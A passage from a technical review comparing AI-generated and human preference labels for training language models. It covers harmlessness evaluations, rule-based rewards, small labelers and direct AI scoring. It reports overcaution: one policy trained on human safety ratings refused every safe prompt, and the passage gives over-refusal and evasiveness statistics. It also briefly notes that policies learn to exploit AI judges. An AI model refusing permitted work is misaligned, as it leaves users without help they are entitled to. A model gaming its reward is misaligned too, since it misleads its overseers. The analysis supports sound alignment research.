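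Both kinds of policy used the same model size, reinforcement-learning settings and training prompts, but they differed in more than the source of their labels. The AI-label policies started from the model already trained on the revisions, while the RLHF policies started from a plain pretrained model. The AI labeler compared answers from the same model that then went through reinforcement learning, while the human labelers had compared answers from models in an earlier project. There were also about four times as many AI labels as human red-team comparisons in the earlier collection.

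The most serious problem is that the policy trained on human labels was evaluated by a different standard from the one it had learned. When two replies were equally harmless, the evaluators were instructed to prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that evaded the question. The workers who produced the training labels had no such instruction and probably favored evasive replies. The evaluators also came from a different company, Surge AI.

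A second measurement suggests that the instruction to penalize evasive answers may have affected the crowdworkers' comparisons. The researchers used ratings from earlier red-team work to train a model to predict how harmful people would find a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to answers to 64 prompts. The model rated the policy trained on human red-team labels as steadily less harmful during training, but in the crowdworkers' comparisons the policy's harmlessness score fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive. If they are right, the AI-label policies scored higher on harmlessness partly because they were more willing to explain themselves.

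### The controlled comparison at Google

Lee and colleagues removed most of these differences. They used the same design as for summaries and helpful dialogue, this time with Anthropic's red-team pairs. The harmless rates were:

| Policy | Harmless rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 64% | 64% |
| Trained on human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Trained on AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The policy trained on AI labels gave harmful answers 12% of the time, against 24% for the policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. They do not report how many answers each rate is based on, but with only 300 per policy, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap would be about ±6 points. The length correction predicts each policy's rate if its answers were, on average, as long as the SFT model's. It raised both rates slightly, so answer length does not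 explain the gap.

This is the largest advantage for AI labels in any of the controlled comparisons, but Lee and colleagues rated these answers only for harmlessness, not for helpfulness. The test also could reveal little about needless refusal, because its prompts came from red-team conversations and included few ordinary requests that an overcautious model might turn down.

Training encouraged both of Google's policies for this task to be evasive because they learned from harmlessness preferences alone, whereas Anthropic had mixed helpfulness labels into its reward model. Only the penalty for drifting from the SFT model kept them close to its more useful style. The AI labeler's prompt may also have encouraged evasiveness. In one of its two worked examples, a user asks how to embezzle money. One reply describes some methods, and the other says "I'm afraid that's not how it works" and asks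 the user to explain. The example reasonably marks the first reply as more harmful, but the reply it favors doesn't explain why embezzlement is wrong. The published figures don't show whether the policy trained on AI labels was more evasive than the other, less evasive or about the same.

### Rule-based rewards and needless refusals

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured both unsafe compliance and over-refusal, which means refusing a request that deserves an answer. They began with a written policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It specified when the model should refuse briefly, decline with sympathy or comply. The model was often supposed to comply with requests to translate, classify or discuss harmful material.

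For the human baseline, annotators who had worked under similar instructions for several months collected four answers to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. When a request called for refusal, they gave a 7 to a short, polite refusal, a lower rating to a wordy one, and a 1 to an answer with forbidden content. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and ordinary helpfulness preferences.

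For the AI version, they broke the policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it apologizes, refuses or criticizes the user. A language model estimated the probability of each statement. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to tune its prompts, and the largest grader judged about 94% of the statements correctly on this set. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

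$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i f_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{help}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on human helpfulness preferences, $f_i$ is a probability from the grader and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers to the same prompts and ranked them by the rules. For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, they minimized

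$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + r_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - r_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the helpfulness model scores working code at 1.0 and a polite refusal at 0.4. Without the rules, the loss is 1.6. If the rules add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 0.5 from the code, the totals are 1.9 and 0.5, and the loss is zero. The reward applies directly to whatever the policy writes during training, so no reward model has to learn the safety rules from labeled pairs.

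The first policy trained on the human safety ratings refused every safe test prompt. It also had a perfect safety score, so a harmless rate alone would miss this failure. The researchers traced the refusals to the choice of answers for comparison. They had asked annotators for diverse answers, but only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. Across all the data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. Although the safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, this imbalance made the policy refuse everything. The researchers then added low-rated refusals to the safe prompts and trained again.

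The corrected policy is the human baseline in this table. The figures are for the largest models, which were comparable in size to GPT-4:

| Safety training | Unsafe answers, rated by people | Safe prompts refused, rated by people | Unsafe answers, WildChat | Safe prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Human ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
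| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Members of the research team judged the answers in the first two result columns without knowing which model had written them. Of the 353 prompts, 283 deserved an answer and 70 a refusal. The standard errors suggest that the unsafe share is a percentage of all answers, including those to safe prompts, so it understates how often the models failed on dangerous ones. The WildChat column is a better measure of those failures because it covers 790 prompts from real users that a filter had marked as unsafe. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

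Human ratings produced the safer policy, while rule-based rewards produced the one that refused less. Mu and colleagues combine the two results in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of safe answers and the share of safe prompts answered. Rule-based rewards score 97.1 and human ratings 91.7. But the model with no safety training scores 95.8, although it gave unsafe answers to nearly a third of the WildChat prompts. The F1 score here reflects over-refusal more than unsafe answers, so a developer who worries most about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human ratings.

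Rule-based rewards and human ratings can be compared more fairly at a similar level of safety. In an experiment with a medium-sized model, Mu and colleagues set large rule weights by hand. Their policy gave unsafe answers 1.4% of the time and refused 12% of safe prompts. The medium-sized policy trained on human ratings gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time and refused 25% of safe prompts. (The appendix seems to have the headings of these two columns reversed, so these figures follow the description in the text.) Rule-based rewards therefore had an advantage beyond being more permissive. Adding them to the reward model trained on human ratings also reduced that policy's refusals of safe prompts by 16 percentage points.

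The XSTest and WildChat columns rely on the same grader that supplied the training reward, which weakens these automatic scores as evidence. An outside classifier, Llama Guard 2, gave the same order. It found unsafe content in 14.3% of the WildChat answers without safety training, 4.8% with rule-based rewards and 1.2% with human ratings.

The two training methods also differ in more than their labels. Annotators chose or wrote the example answers for one trained model, and a language model wrote them for the other. Only one of the two safety signals passed through a reward model. The experiment therefore compares two complete ways of enforcing a written policy, which is useful to a developer but cannot show that an AI judges harm better than a person.

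### Tests from 2025

*More is Less* (2025) compared sources of answers for the preference pairs used in safety training with DPO. Models trained on pairs of their own answers resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than models trained on pairs that included answers from people or other models. Using a stronger model's answer as the preferred one in every pair was especially damaging. Performance on general tasks changed relatively little.

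When training used answers from outside the models, the loss fell quickly but the models remained unsafe. The researchers suspect the models learned superficial differences between their own answers and the outside ones, which would let them predict the label without learning what makes an answer safe. Curci and colleagues gave a similar explanation for poor results with weak answer pairs on general tasks.

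This finding is another reason for caution about Anthropic's comparison, where the AI labels were for answers from the model in training and the human labels were for answers from older models. Some of the improvement that crowdworkers saw may have come from using pairs that better matched the model being trained. That can't explain the Google result, because both policies learned from the same pairs.

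Constitutional AI also depends on the model's ability to improve its own answers, which smaller models may lack. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8%, but helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%. The final model, trained with DPO, also showed clear signs of model collapse, a breakdown that can occur when a model trains on its own output. Zhang suggests that the small model's answers were not good enough to learn from. The result shows that the method can reduce harm in a small model, but the baseline was not trained on human harmlessness labels, so we can't tell whether those labels would have reduced harm with fewer side effects.

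### Consistent judgments or a matching standard

One explanation for the Google result is that the AI labeler was more consistent. PaLM 2 Large judged every pair with the same prompt, while crowdworkers each followed their own idea of harm. Random inconsistency weakens the preference a reward model learns without reversing it. If 90% of careful judgments favor answer A, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap in scores at $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins only 70% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 0.85. Training then pushes the policy less strongly toward A, and with limited data the reward model will rank some kinds of pair wrongly.

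Inconsistent labeling alone does not convincingly explain the 12-point gap, though. Anthropic's helpfulness labels came from the same project, and the low agreement of about 63% between researchers and workers applied to a mixture of helpfulness and red-team data. Yet policies trained on human and AI labels tied on helpful dialogue. The red-team labels would have to be much noisier than the helpfulness labels to account for the gap, but a reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out choices only slightly less well for harmlessness (72%) than for helpfulness (76%). The result also does not show the value of written rules, because the Google prompt had none. It asked which response was more harmful and gave two examples.

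A mismatch in standards could do more damage than random noise because it biases many labels in the same direction. Google's raters judged the harmfulness of a finished answer from outside the conversation, and the AI labeler did nearly the same. The crowdworkers chose between replies while they were still attacking the model, and some may have picked the reply that gave them the best opening for their next message, even when the other was worse. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why the human labels were good enough for helpfulness but fell short on harmlessness. Anthropic's own comparison has a documented mismatch, since its evaluators had an instruction about evasiveness that the original workers lacked.

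OpenAI's experiment helps separate the explanations because the annotators and the grader worked from the same written policy. The model trained on human ratings still refused about five times as many safe prompts as the one trained with the grader. Unclear instructions caused some errors. In one experiment, annotators favored answers to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. But the worst failure occurred because the data lacked examples of bad refusals, and better judges could not have fixed that by rating the same answers. A rule-based reward penalizes a needless refusal whenever the model produces one, even if no dataset includes an example of it.

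On this evidence, the AI advantage comes more from how developers collected and used the human labels than from any general weakness in human judgments of harm. AI labels still have a practical advantage because they are easier to replace. When Anthropic's researchers decided they no longer wanted evasive answers, their old human labels still favored such answers, and replacing those labels would have meant collecting new data. With an AI labeler, they could rewrite the principles and label the pairs again.

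A fairer test would have people who did not take part in the red-team conversations relabel the response pairs, using the same written standard as a current AI labeler. Raters would then judge the policies trained on the human and AI labels, on both dangerous and ordinary requests. If the two policies did equally well, the problem would be how Anthropic collected its human labels in 2022. If the policy trained on the new human labels still gave more harmful answers without being more useful, that would be much stronger evidence that AI labelers judge harm better than people do.

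## Whether the AI labeler must be larger than the model it trains

In the Google comparisons described so far, the largest PaLM 2 model supplied labels to train the smallest. But a team training the most capable model available has no larger model to use as a labeler, and a small team may not be able to afford a large one. Whether a labeler no larger than the policy can provide useful labels seems to depend mostly on whether it is only prompted or has first been trained on human labels.

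### Prompted labelers of three sizes

Lee and colleagues had each size of PaLM 2 choose between Reddit summaries and compared the choices with those of the human annotators:

| Labeler | Agreement with people | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

The researchers kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, so the smallest model disagreed with people on more than a third of relatively clear cases.

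Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias contributed to the decline, and a rough calculation supports this for the smallest model. The calculation assumes that when a labeler sticks to one position, its averaged label agrees with people half the time. The Small model must then have agreed with people on about 80% of its remaining pairs to reach 73.8% overall. A labeler with the same 80% agreement on those pairs but the Extra-Small model's position bias would agree with people on about 63% of all pairs, almost exactly what the Extra-Small model achieved. The drop from Large to Small needs another explanation, since those two models had nearly the same position bias.

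The researchers then trained a policy with the Extra-Small model as the labeler, so that labeler and policy were the same size. Human raters preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the Large model's labels. After length correction, both figures were 59%. The labeler and the starting policy were different versions of the same model, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to summarize Reddit posts. (On helpful dialogue, a policy also improved when its own starting checkpoint scored its answers directly.)

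The uncorrected three-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but this is weak evidence that the two labelers were equally good, because that p-value corresponds to a 95% interval from roughly zero to 6 points in favor of the Large labeler. The tie after correcting for length is more encouraging, but raters never compared these two policies directly, nor did they compare the same-size policy with the one trained on human labels.

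Even a gap of 6 points would be small for labelers whose agreement with people differed by 15 points. The reward model may have filtered out some of the smallest labeler's mistakes. Averaging over both orders had already weakened the labels where that labeler chose the same position each time. The reward model also scores each summary separately, so it cannot learn to favor whichever comes second. It matched held-out human choices 66.4% of the time, more often than the labeler had matched people in the earlier sample. With the Large labeler, the reward model matched people less often than the labeler did, at 74.2% against 78.0%. These figures are only suggestive because the labelers and reward models judged different pairs, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the reward model filtered out mistakes.

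The experiment shows that a policy can improve on SFT without a larger model labeling its training data, but it gives less reason to choose a small prompted labeler when a larger one is available. Lee and colleagues point out that the labeler runs only while the preference dataset is being built, not throughout reinforcement learning, so even a very large one may be affordable.

### A small labeler that first learns from people

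*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) used a far smaller labeler, OPT-125M. This open model from 2022 has 125 million parameters, and it labeled data for policies with up to 13 billion, about a hundred times its size. Unlike Google's labelers, it was first trained on human preferences.

The researchers started with about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and split them into two parts. On the first part, they kept the human labels and used them to train OPT-125M, first by SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. They hid the human labels on the second part and had OPT-125M supply new ones. For each answer, they calculated

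$$r_w(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_w$ is the small model after DPO and $\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same model before it. This is the implicit reward from the derivation of DPO, without the term that cancels. The answer with the higher value becomes the preferred one. If DPO made answer A three times as probable and answer B only twice as probable, A wins, even if B was the more probable answer to begin with.

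The larger policies then learned from the second part of the data with the new labels, again by SFT followed by DPO. For comparison, Tao and Li trained policies of the same size on the same pairs with the original human labels. A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores meaning better answers. They also repeated the experiment with two other small labelers:

| Source of labels | OPT-1.3B policy | Mistral 7B policy |
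|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

For the OPT policy, the results suggest a tie more than a win for the small labelers. Over five other random splits of the data, labels from OPT-125M led to an average score of 4.81 and human labels to 4.67. The reported variances were 0.12 and 0.14, which are standard deviations of more than 0.3, so the difference is well within the variation between runs. No people rated the answers, but GPT-4 compared five of the policies with their counterparts trained on human labels, on 100 prompts each, and the win rates were close to 50%.

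Tao and Li also varied the size of the labeler while keeping the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, all trained on the human-labeled part of the dataset, led to nearly the same scores. Labels from GPT-4, which was only prompted, led to slightly lower scores. GPT-4 was by far the most capable of the four, but it had not been trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

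Using the small labeler did not necessarily save human work. In a further experiment on Reddit summaries, Tao and Li trained it on 46,000 human-labeled pairs and had it label another 46,000. They trained the comparison policy on human labels for that second set, so each policy depended on 46,000 human judgments. A test on dialogue is more relevant to labeling cost because it used less human data. When only a sixteenth of the dialogue pairs (about 6,000) kept their human labels, the resulting policy still scored close to the one trained on human labels for all the remaining pairs.

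### Training on the labeler's disagreements with people

OPT-125M chose the same answer as the human annotator on only 60.6% of the pairs it labeled. To find out how much the disagreements mattered, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B separately on the pairs where the two labels matched and on the pairs where they differed. They also made a control dataset with the same rate of disagreement by reversing human labels at random.

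| Pairs used for training | Labels from OPT-125M | Human labels with random reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match the human choice | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict it | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The policy trained with DPO only on labels that contradicted human judgment scored 1.79 points higher than the untuned model, which scored about 2.2. But the policy had also been through SFT, where imitating reasonable answers could account for much of the gain, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of DPO alone.

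The control is a better comparison because both sets in the last row contradict the human choice on every pair. The policy trained on OPT-125M's disagreements still scored about 2.5 points higher than the one trained on random reversals, so the difference must come largely from which pairs the sets contain. OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people when the two answers were close in quality. On those pairs, the reward model scored the human-preferred answer only 0.36 points higher on average, compared with 2.27 on the pairs where labeler and human agreed.

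The small model's choice sometimes looks better than the human annotator's. When a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the annotator preferred a reply that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. OPT-125M chose one that suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The reward model also scored the list of vegetables higher, and it agreed with OPT-125M on 44.3% of all its disagreements with human annotators.

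That still leaves people ahead on more than half of them. Across all pairs, the reward model put the human-preferred answer ahead by 1.52 points on average and OPT-125M's choice ahead by 1.23. The same reward model therefore rated the human labels as better, although it gave the two trained policies similar scores. Tao and Li's results show that a labeler's errors can be fairly harmless, but they don't show that a 125-million-parameter model judges answers better than people do. (Why labels that often disagree with people can still train a good policy is a broader question about agreement.)

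### Giving more weight to confident labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, repeated the procedure and improved the small labeler. They replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single score and trained it on human-labeled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, the usual way to train a reward model. On Anthropic's combined dialogue data, OPT-125M then agreed with people 63.8% of the time. With Tao and Li's training method, it agreed only 52.1% of the time, barely above chance and well below the 60.6% in the original study. The two teams filtered the data differently and used different training settings, but it is not clear which difference mattered.

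With the labeler trained by the newer method, size had only a modest effect:

| Qwen2.5 labeler | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 63.9% |
| 3 billion | 64.5% |
| 7 billion | 65.7% |

A fourteenfold increase in labeler size raised agreement by 3.2 points, averaged over harmless dialogue, helpful dialogue and Reddit summaries. For OPT-125M, training on 30% of the human-labeled data instead of 10% raised average agreement from 60.4% to 64.8%. The two tests used different model families, but they suggest that a developer with a small labeler may gain more from extra human labels than from a bigger model.

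Afzali and colleagues also used the labeler's confidence. If it gives the preferred answer a score of $s^+$ and the rejected answer $s^-$, they multiply that pair's DPO loss by

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5\big)$$

This weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. A gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.24, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. Pairs on which the labeler is nearly undecided therefore have little effect on the policy. Google's soft labels also preserved the labeler's uncertainty, but they trained the reward model to treat such answers as nearly equal instead of reducing the pair's weight.

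The researchers measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's. They gave the labeler human labels for 30% of the pairs, had it label the rest, and compared the result with DPO on human labels for the whole dataset. Averaged over four datasets, the weighted method scored 68.8% for OPT-1.3B and 70.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 66.4% and 65.1% for DPO with all the human labels. Much larger policies could also learn from a very small labeler. On dialogue, a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 80.6% with weighted labels from a half-billion-parameter labeler, 81.4% with Tao and Li's unweighted labels, and 78.8% with human labels on the same pairs.

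These gains are uncertain because each result comes from a single training run and the human baseline varies within the paper. For OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for the combined dialogue data, the result is 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another for what appears to be the same setup, a larger difference than most of the reported improvements. Each policy also started from an SFT model trained on the answers its own label source preferred. If the researchers compared each policy with its own SFT model, as their description suggests, a weaker SFT model would have made a gain easier to show.

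The comparison also changes both the labeler and the weighting, because the small labeler's labels had confidence weights and the human labels did not. Ambiguous pairs could hold back training whether a person or a model labels them. Xu and colleagues found that human labels produced better policies after a reward model had corrected them, so applying the same confidence weights to the human labels might well have helped too.

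When Afzali and colleagues used Tao and Li's labels without weighting, small labelers did not consistently do as well as people. On Reddit summaries, all four OPT policies did worse with those labels than with human ones, averaging 50.0% against 55.2%. Tao and Li had found the opposite with OPT models. The Qwen policies did about equally well with AI and human labels, at 58.7% and 58.1%.

### Labels from a model's own activations

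The probe in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* needs only about 500 human-labeled pairs. The researchers run each prompt and answer through the model they want to train and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token in layers just past the middle. A linear probe then turns these numbers, $h$, into an estimate that a person would prefer the answer:

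$$f(h) = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

Training on the 500 pairs changes only the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The probe can then label 50,000 new pairs by marking the answer with the higher estimate in each pair as preferred. The labeler is therefore the policy's own starting model plus a very small classifier.

The researchers also asked instruction-tuned models to choose answers from a written rubric, without any training on the 500 pairs. This makes it possible to compare prompting with training for the same models:

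| Model | Anthropic dialogue: prompted | Anthropic dialogue: probe | UltraFeedback: prompted | UltraFeedback: probe | Nectar: prompted | Nectar: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.6% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 60.0% | 49.8% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 62.8% | 85.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.2% | | 71.2% | | 89.9% | |

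On UltraFeedback and Nectar, another public preference dataset, prompted accuracy rises from chance to high levels as the models get larger, while the probe's accuracy changes much less. The probe is far more accurate than prompting for the smallest model, but prompting matches it at 4 billion parameters. The models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. Since UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, a high score there means that a model agrees with GPT-4, not with people.

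The prompted results on Anthropic's human-labeled data are harder to explain. Even the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, whereas PaLM 2 Large, with a plain prompt, had agreed with the same crowdworkers on 67.8% of helpfulness pairs and 69.4% of harmlessness pairs. A faulty rubric or strong position bias might account for some of this gap. Automatic prompt optimization brought little improvement in the 0.6B and 4B models, but that does not explain the 14B result.

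In the human evaluation described earlier, four people on campus judged only 250 pairs of answers in total, across two policy models. The probe's labels beat the original ones under IPO but lost to them under DPO. With DPO and Llama 3.2 3B, the policy trained on the original labels won 65.1% of comparisons and the probe-label policy won 20.9%. The paper describes 250 comparisons behind each result, but no whole number of wins out of 250 gives the reported percentages, and the 76.2% win rate under IPO could come from as few as 21 comparisons. With 21 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 55% to 89%.

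The AI judge's verdicts also contradict this IPO result, although the researchers report that the AI and human evaluations agree. For the same model and algorithm, the judge preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 44.8% of comparisons and the one trained on the probe's labels in 34.4%. It even preferred a policy trained on random labels to the probe-label policy, 53.8% to 28.2%, while people preferred the probe-label policy, 52.6% to 26.3%. Under DPO, the human verdicts do not clearly favor the probe either. For Llama, the probe-label and random-label policies each won 28.1% of comparisons, and the rest were ties.

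The probe is more convincing as a way to get more out of a small set of human labels. According to the AI judge, a DPO policy trained on the probe's labels usually beat one trained directly on 500 or 1,000 original labels, but lost to one trained on 2,500.

### Why size matters more for prompted labelers

A prompted labeler has to rely on its earlier training to apply a general instruction, such as "choose the better summary". The smallest models often cannot do this reliably, and many choose based on the order in which the answers appear. A labeler trained on human preferences learns from thousands of examples of the choices it should reproduce. It can learn a usable rule for a familiar kind of task even if it could not write a good answer itself.

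The second kind of labeler is essentially a reward model. Tao and Li's small model learned from human comparisons, as any RLHF reward model does, but it labeled a fixed set of pairs for DPO instead of scoring new answers. Their result is good evidence that a reward model can be much smaller than the policy, but not that AI judgment can replace human feedback, because the labeler learned its standard from people.

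A larger prompted labeler may not be enough if the developer wants the preferences of a particular group. The probe researchers examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. In the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 1B, the activations for preferred and rejected answers had clearly different averages. The difference was smaller in the version already trained on mainstream preferences. The researchers take this as a sign that standard preference training makes models worse at judging what other populations prefer. If so, a few hundred labels from people in the group could be more useful than a larger general-purpose labeler.

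The weak effect of size on trained labelers may also be partly due to how they were trained. The probe researchers suggest that accuracy of about 60% on Anthropic's dialogue data is close to the limit, because people agreed only slightly more often. But Google's reward models, built on the smallest PaLM 2, predicted held-out human choices 76% of the time for helpfulness, 72% for harmlessness and 79% for summaries after training on the full human-labeled sets. Afzali and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter labeler reached 67%, 67% and 63%. The test pairs differed, but Afzali and colleagues' labelers probably had room to improve, and size alone seems to have done little to close the gap.

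### Weak supervision of stronger models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels to simulate people supervising models more capable than themselves. According to Tao and Li, the work covered reward modeling and classification, and the models trained on weak labels performed noticeably worse than those trained on human labels. Tao and Li argue that their own near-ties challenge this conclusion.

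The two findings can both be right because they measure different things. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a trained model predicted the correct label, while Tao and Li scored the answers that a trained policy wrote. The Google study measured both reward model accuracy and policy quality for summaries. A reward model trained on the Extra-Small labeler's choices predicted human preferences with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels. Yet the corresponding policies' win rates over SFT differed by only 5 points, or 2 after length correction. A weak labeler can therefore make the reward model clearly less accurate without making the policy's answers worse to the same degree.

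Summaries and everyday conversation are also an easy test of weak supervision. A small labeler can learn that people like direct, relevant answers, and its mistakes are often on pairs where either choice is acceptable. On a difficult proof or a subtle programming bug, one answer may be right and the other wrong, and the labeler may prefer the wrong one because it looks more complete, as ChatGPT often did in the Tencent study. None of the small-labeler experiments here tested policies on such problems.

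## Asking the judge for rewards directly or training a reward model on its labels

Developers usually train a reward model on an AI labeler's preferences, then use it to score the policy's answers. They can instead have the labeler score each answer directly while the policy trains. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF, and tested it on summarization with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the weakest of their three labelers. Training on the labeler's direct scores produced a better policy than using a reward model trained on its labels. Later studies have replaced the single score with rubrics and checklists, and several have found that policies learn to exploit these judges.

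### How ratings become a reward

The judge reads the prompt and one answer, with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 10. For summaries, 1 means awful and 10 means perfect. For dialogue, the scale runs from useless and dishonest to perfectly helpful and honest. As with pairwise labels, Lee and colleagues use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible ratings. They divide the ten probabilities by their sum and take the weighted mean:

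$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

Suppose the judge gives a summary probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for ratings of 6, 7 and 8. The score is $0.2\times 6 + 0.5\times 7 + 0.3\times 8 = 7.1$. Lee and colleagues then rescale the score to run from −1 to 1. They do not print the formula, but a linear rescaling would be

$$r = \frac{s-5.5}{4.5}$$

which turns 7.1 into about 0.36. The policy receives this number where it would otherwise receive the reward model's score, and the rest of the training stays the same.

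The weighted mean reflects small differences that a single rating would not show. If the judge gives another summary probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same three ratings, its score is 6.9 and its reward is about 0.31. The most likely rating is 7 for both summaries, so using only that rating would give them equal rewards.

### The Google comparison

On summaries, Lee and colleagues compared direct scoring with their same-size experiment, in which PaLM 2 Extra-Small labeled pairs and a reward model learned from the labels. Human raters judged the resulting policies:

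| Comparison on summaries | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores against SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Reward model against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scores against reward model | 60% | 56% |

The uncorrected differences were statistically significant, but Lee and colleagues report no test for the corrected ones. Distinguishing a 56% win rate from a tie would take about 270 independent comparisons, and they do not say how many they had. Because win rates over SFT varied between rounds of rating, the head-to-head result is better evidence than the gap between 74% and 68%.

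The small judge also compares well with the large one. The policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels through a reward model beat SFT 71% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length. Raters never compared that policy with the directly scored one, but a developer could reasonably conclude that how a judge is used may matter as much as its size.

On helpful dialogue, the directly scored policy beat SFT 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels and 64% for the one trained on human labels. The judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the model improved without a stronger teacher or any new human labels. Lee and colleagues did not train a reward model on the small judge's dialogue labels or give a length-corrected figure for this result. The result therefore shows that direct scoring works on dialogue, but not that it works better than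 a reward model.

### Why direct scoring might work better

Lee and colleagues suggest that the gain on summaries came from avoiding a stale reward model and from using the judge's preferences without distilling them first. The two policies also differed in the format of the judgments, which alone could explain the gain.

The reward model was probably stale from the start, because it was trained on summaries from older models rather than from the PaLM 2 policy. A prompted judge is not fitted to a fixed set of summaries, so it cannot go stale in this way, though it can still misjudge unusual text. Developers can refresh a reward model by labeling the current policy's answers and retraining on them, which takes time. Lee and colleagues did not try this. If direct scoring still beat a regularly refreshed reward model, staleness could not be the main reason for its advantage.

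Distillation could lose information because the reward model only approximates the labeler's choices, but the available figures show little sign of this. The reward model agreed with people more often than the small labeler did (66.4% against 62.7%). They were tested on different sets, and the labeler's was probably easier because it included only pairs on which the annotator was confident. The reward model may still have been less accurate than the labeler on the policy's own summaries, which neither test covered.

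The two kinds of judgment differed in several ways at once. For the reward model, the labeler compared two summaries under detailed instructions and wrote out its reasoning first. For direct scoring, it rated one summary after a short instruction, without written reasoning. The number of summaries matters because the small labeler had often chosen by position, which it can't do when it sees only one summary. Direct scoring may have helped this labeler mainly by removing position bias, its worst defect. If so, PaLM 2 Large would gain less because it had much less position bias, but Lee and colleagues did not use it for direct scoring.

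*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that the format of AI feedback matters. Scores from AI judges agreed with people consistently more often than pairwise choices from the same kind of judge. Policies trained on the scores also did better than policies trained on live pairwise labels, both when GPT-4-Turbo evaluated them and on a conversation benchmark. The second result is harder to interpret because the policies trained on scores used the paper's own algorithm, a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning.

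A simple experiment could separate format from the other explanations. The small labeler would score both summaries in each old pair, and the higher-scoring summary would become the preferred one. If a reward model trained on those labels matched direct scoring, the single-score format would account for the gain.

### Labeling the policy's own answers during training

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept pairwise labels but collected them during training. At each step, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, an AI annotator compares them in both orders, and DPO updates the policy on the labeled pair. The updated policy writes the next pair, so the labels always compare answers from the current policy. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the policy and PaLM 2 Large as the annotator, as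 in the main Google experiment.

They compared this online DPO with ordinary DPO on the existing human labels, and people rated the answers:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Ordinary DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
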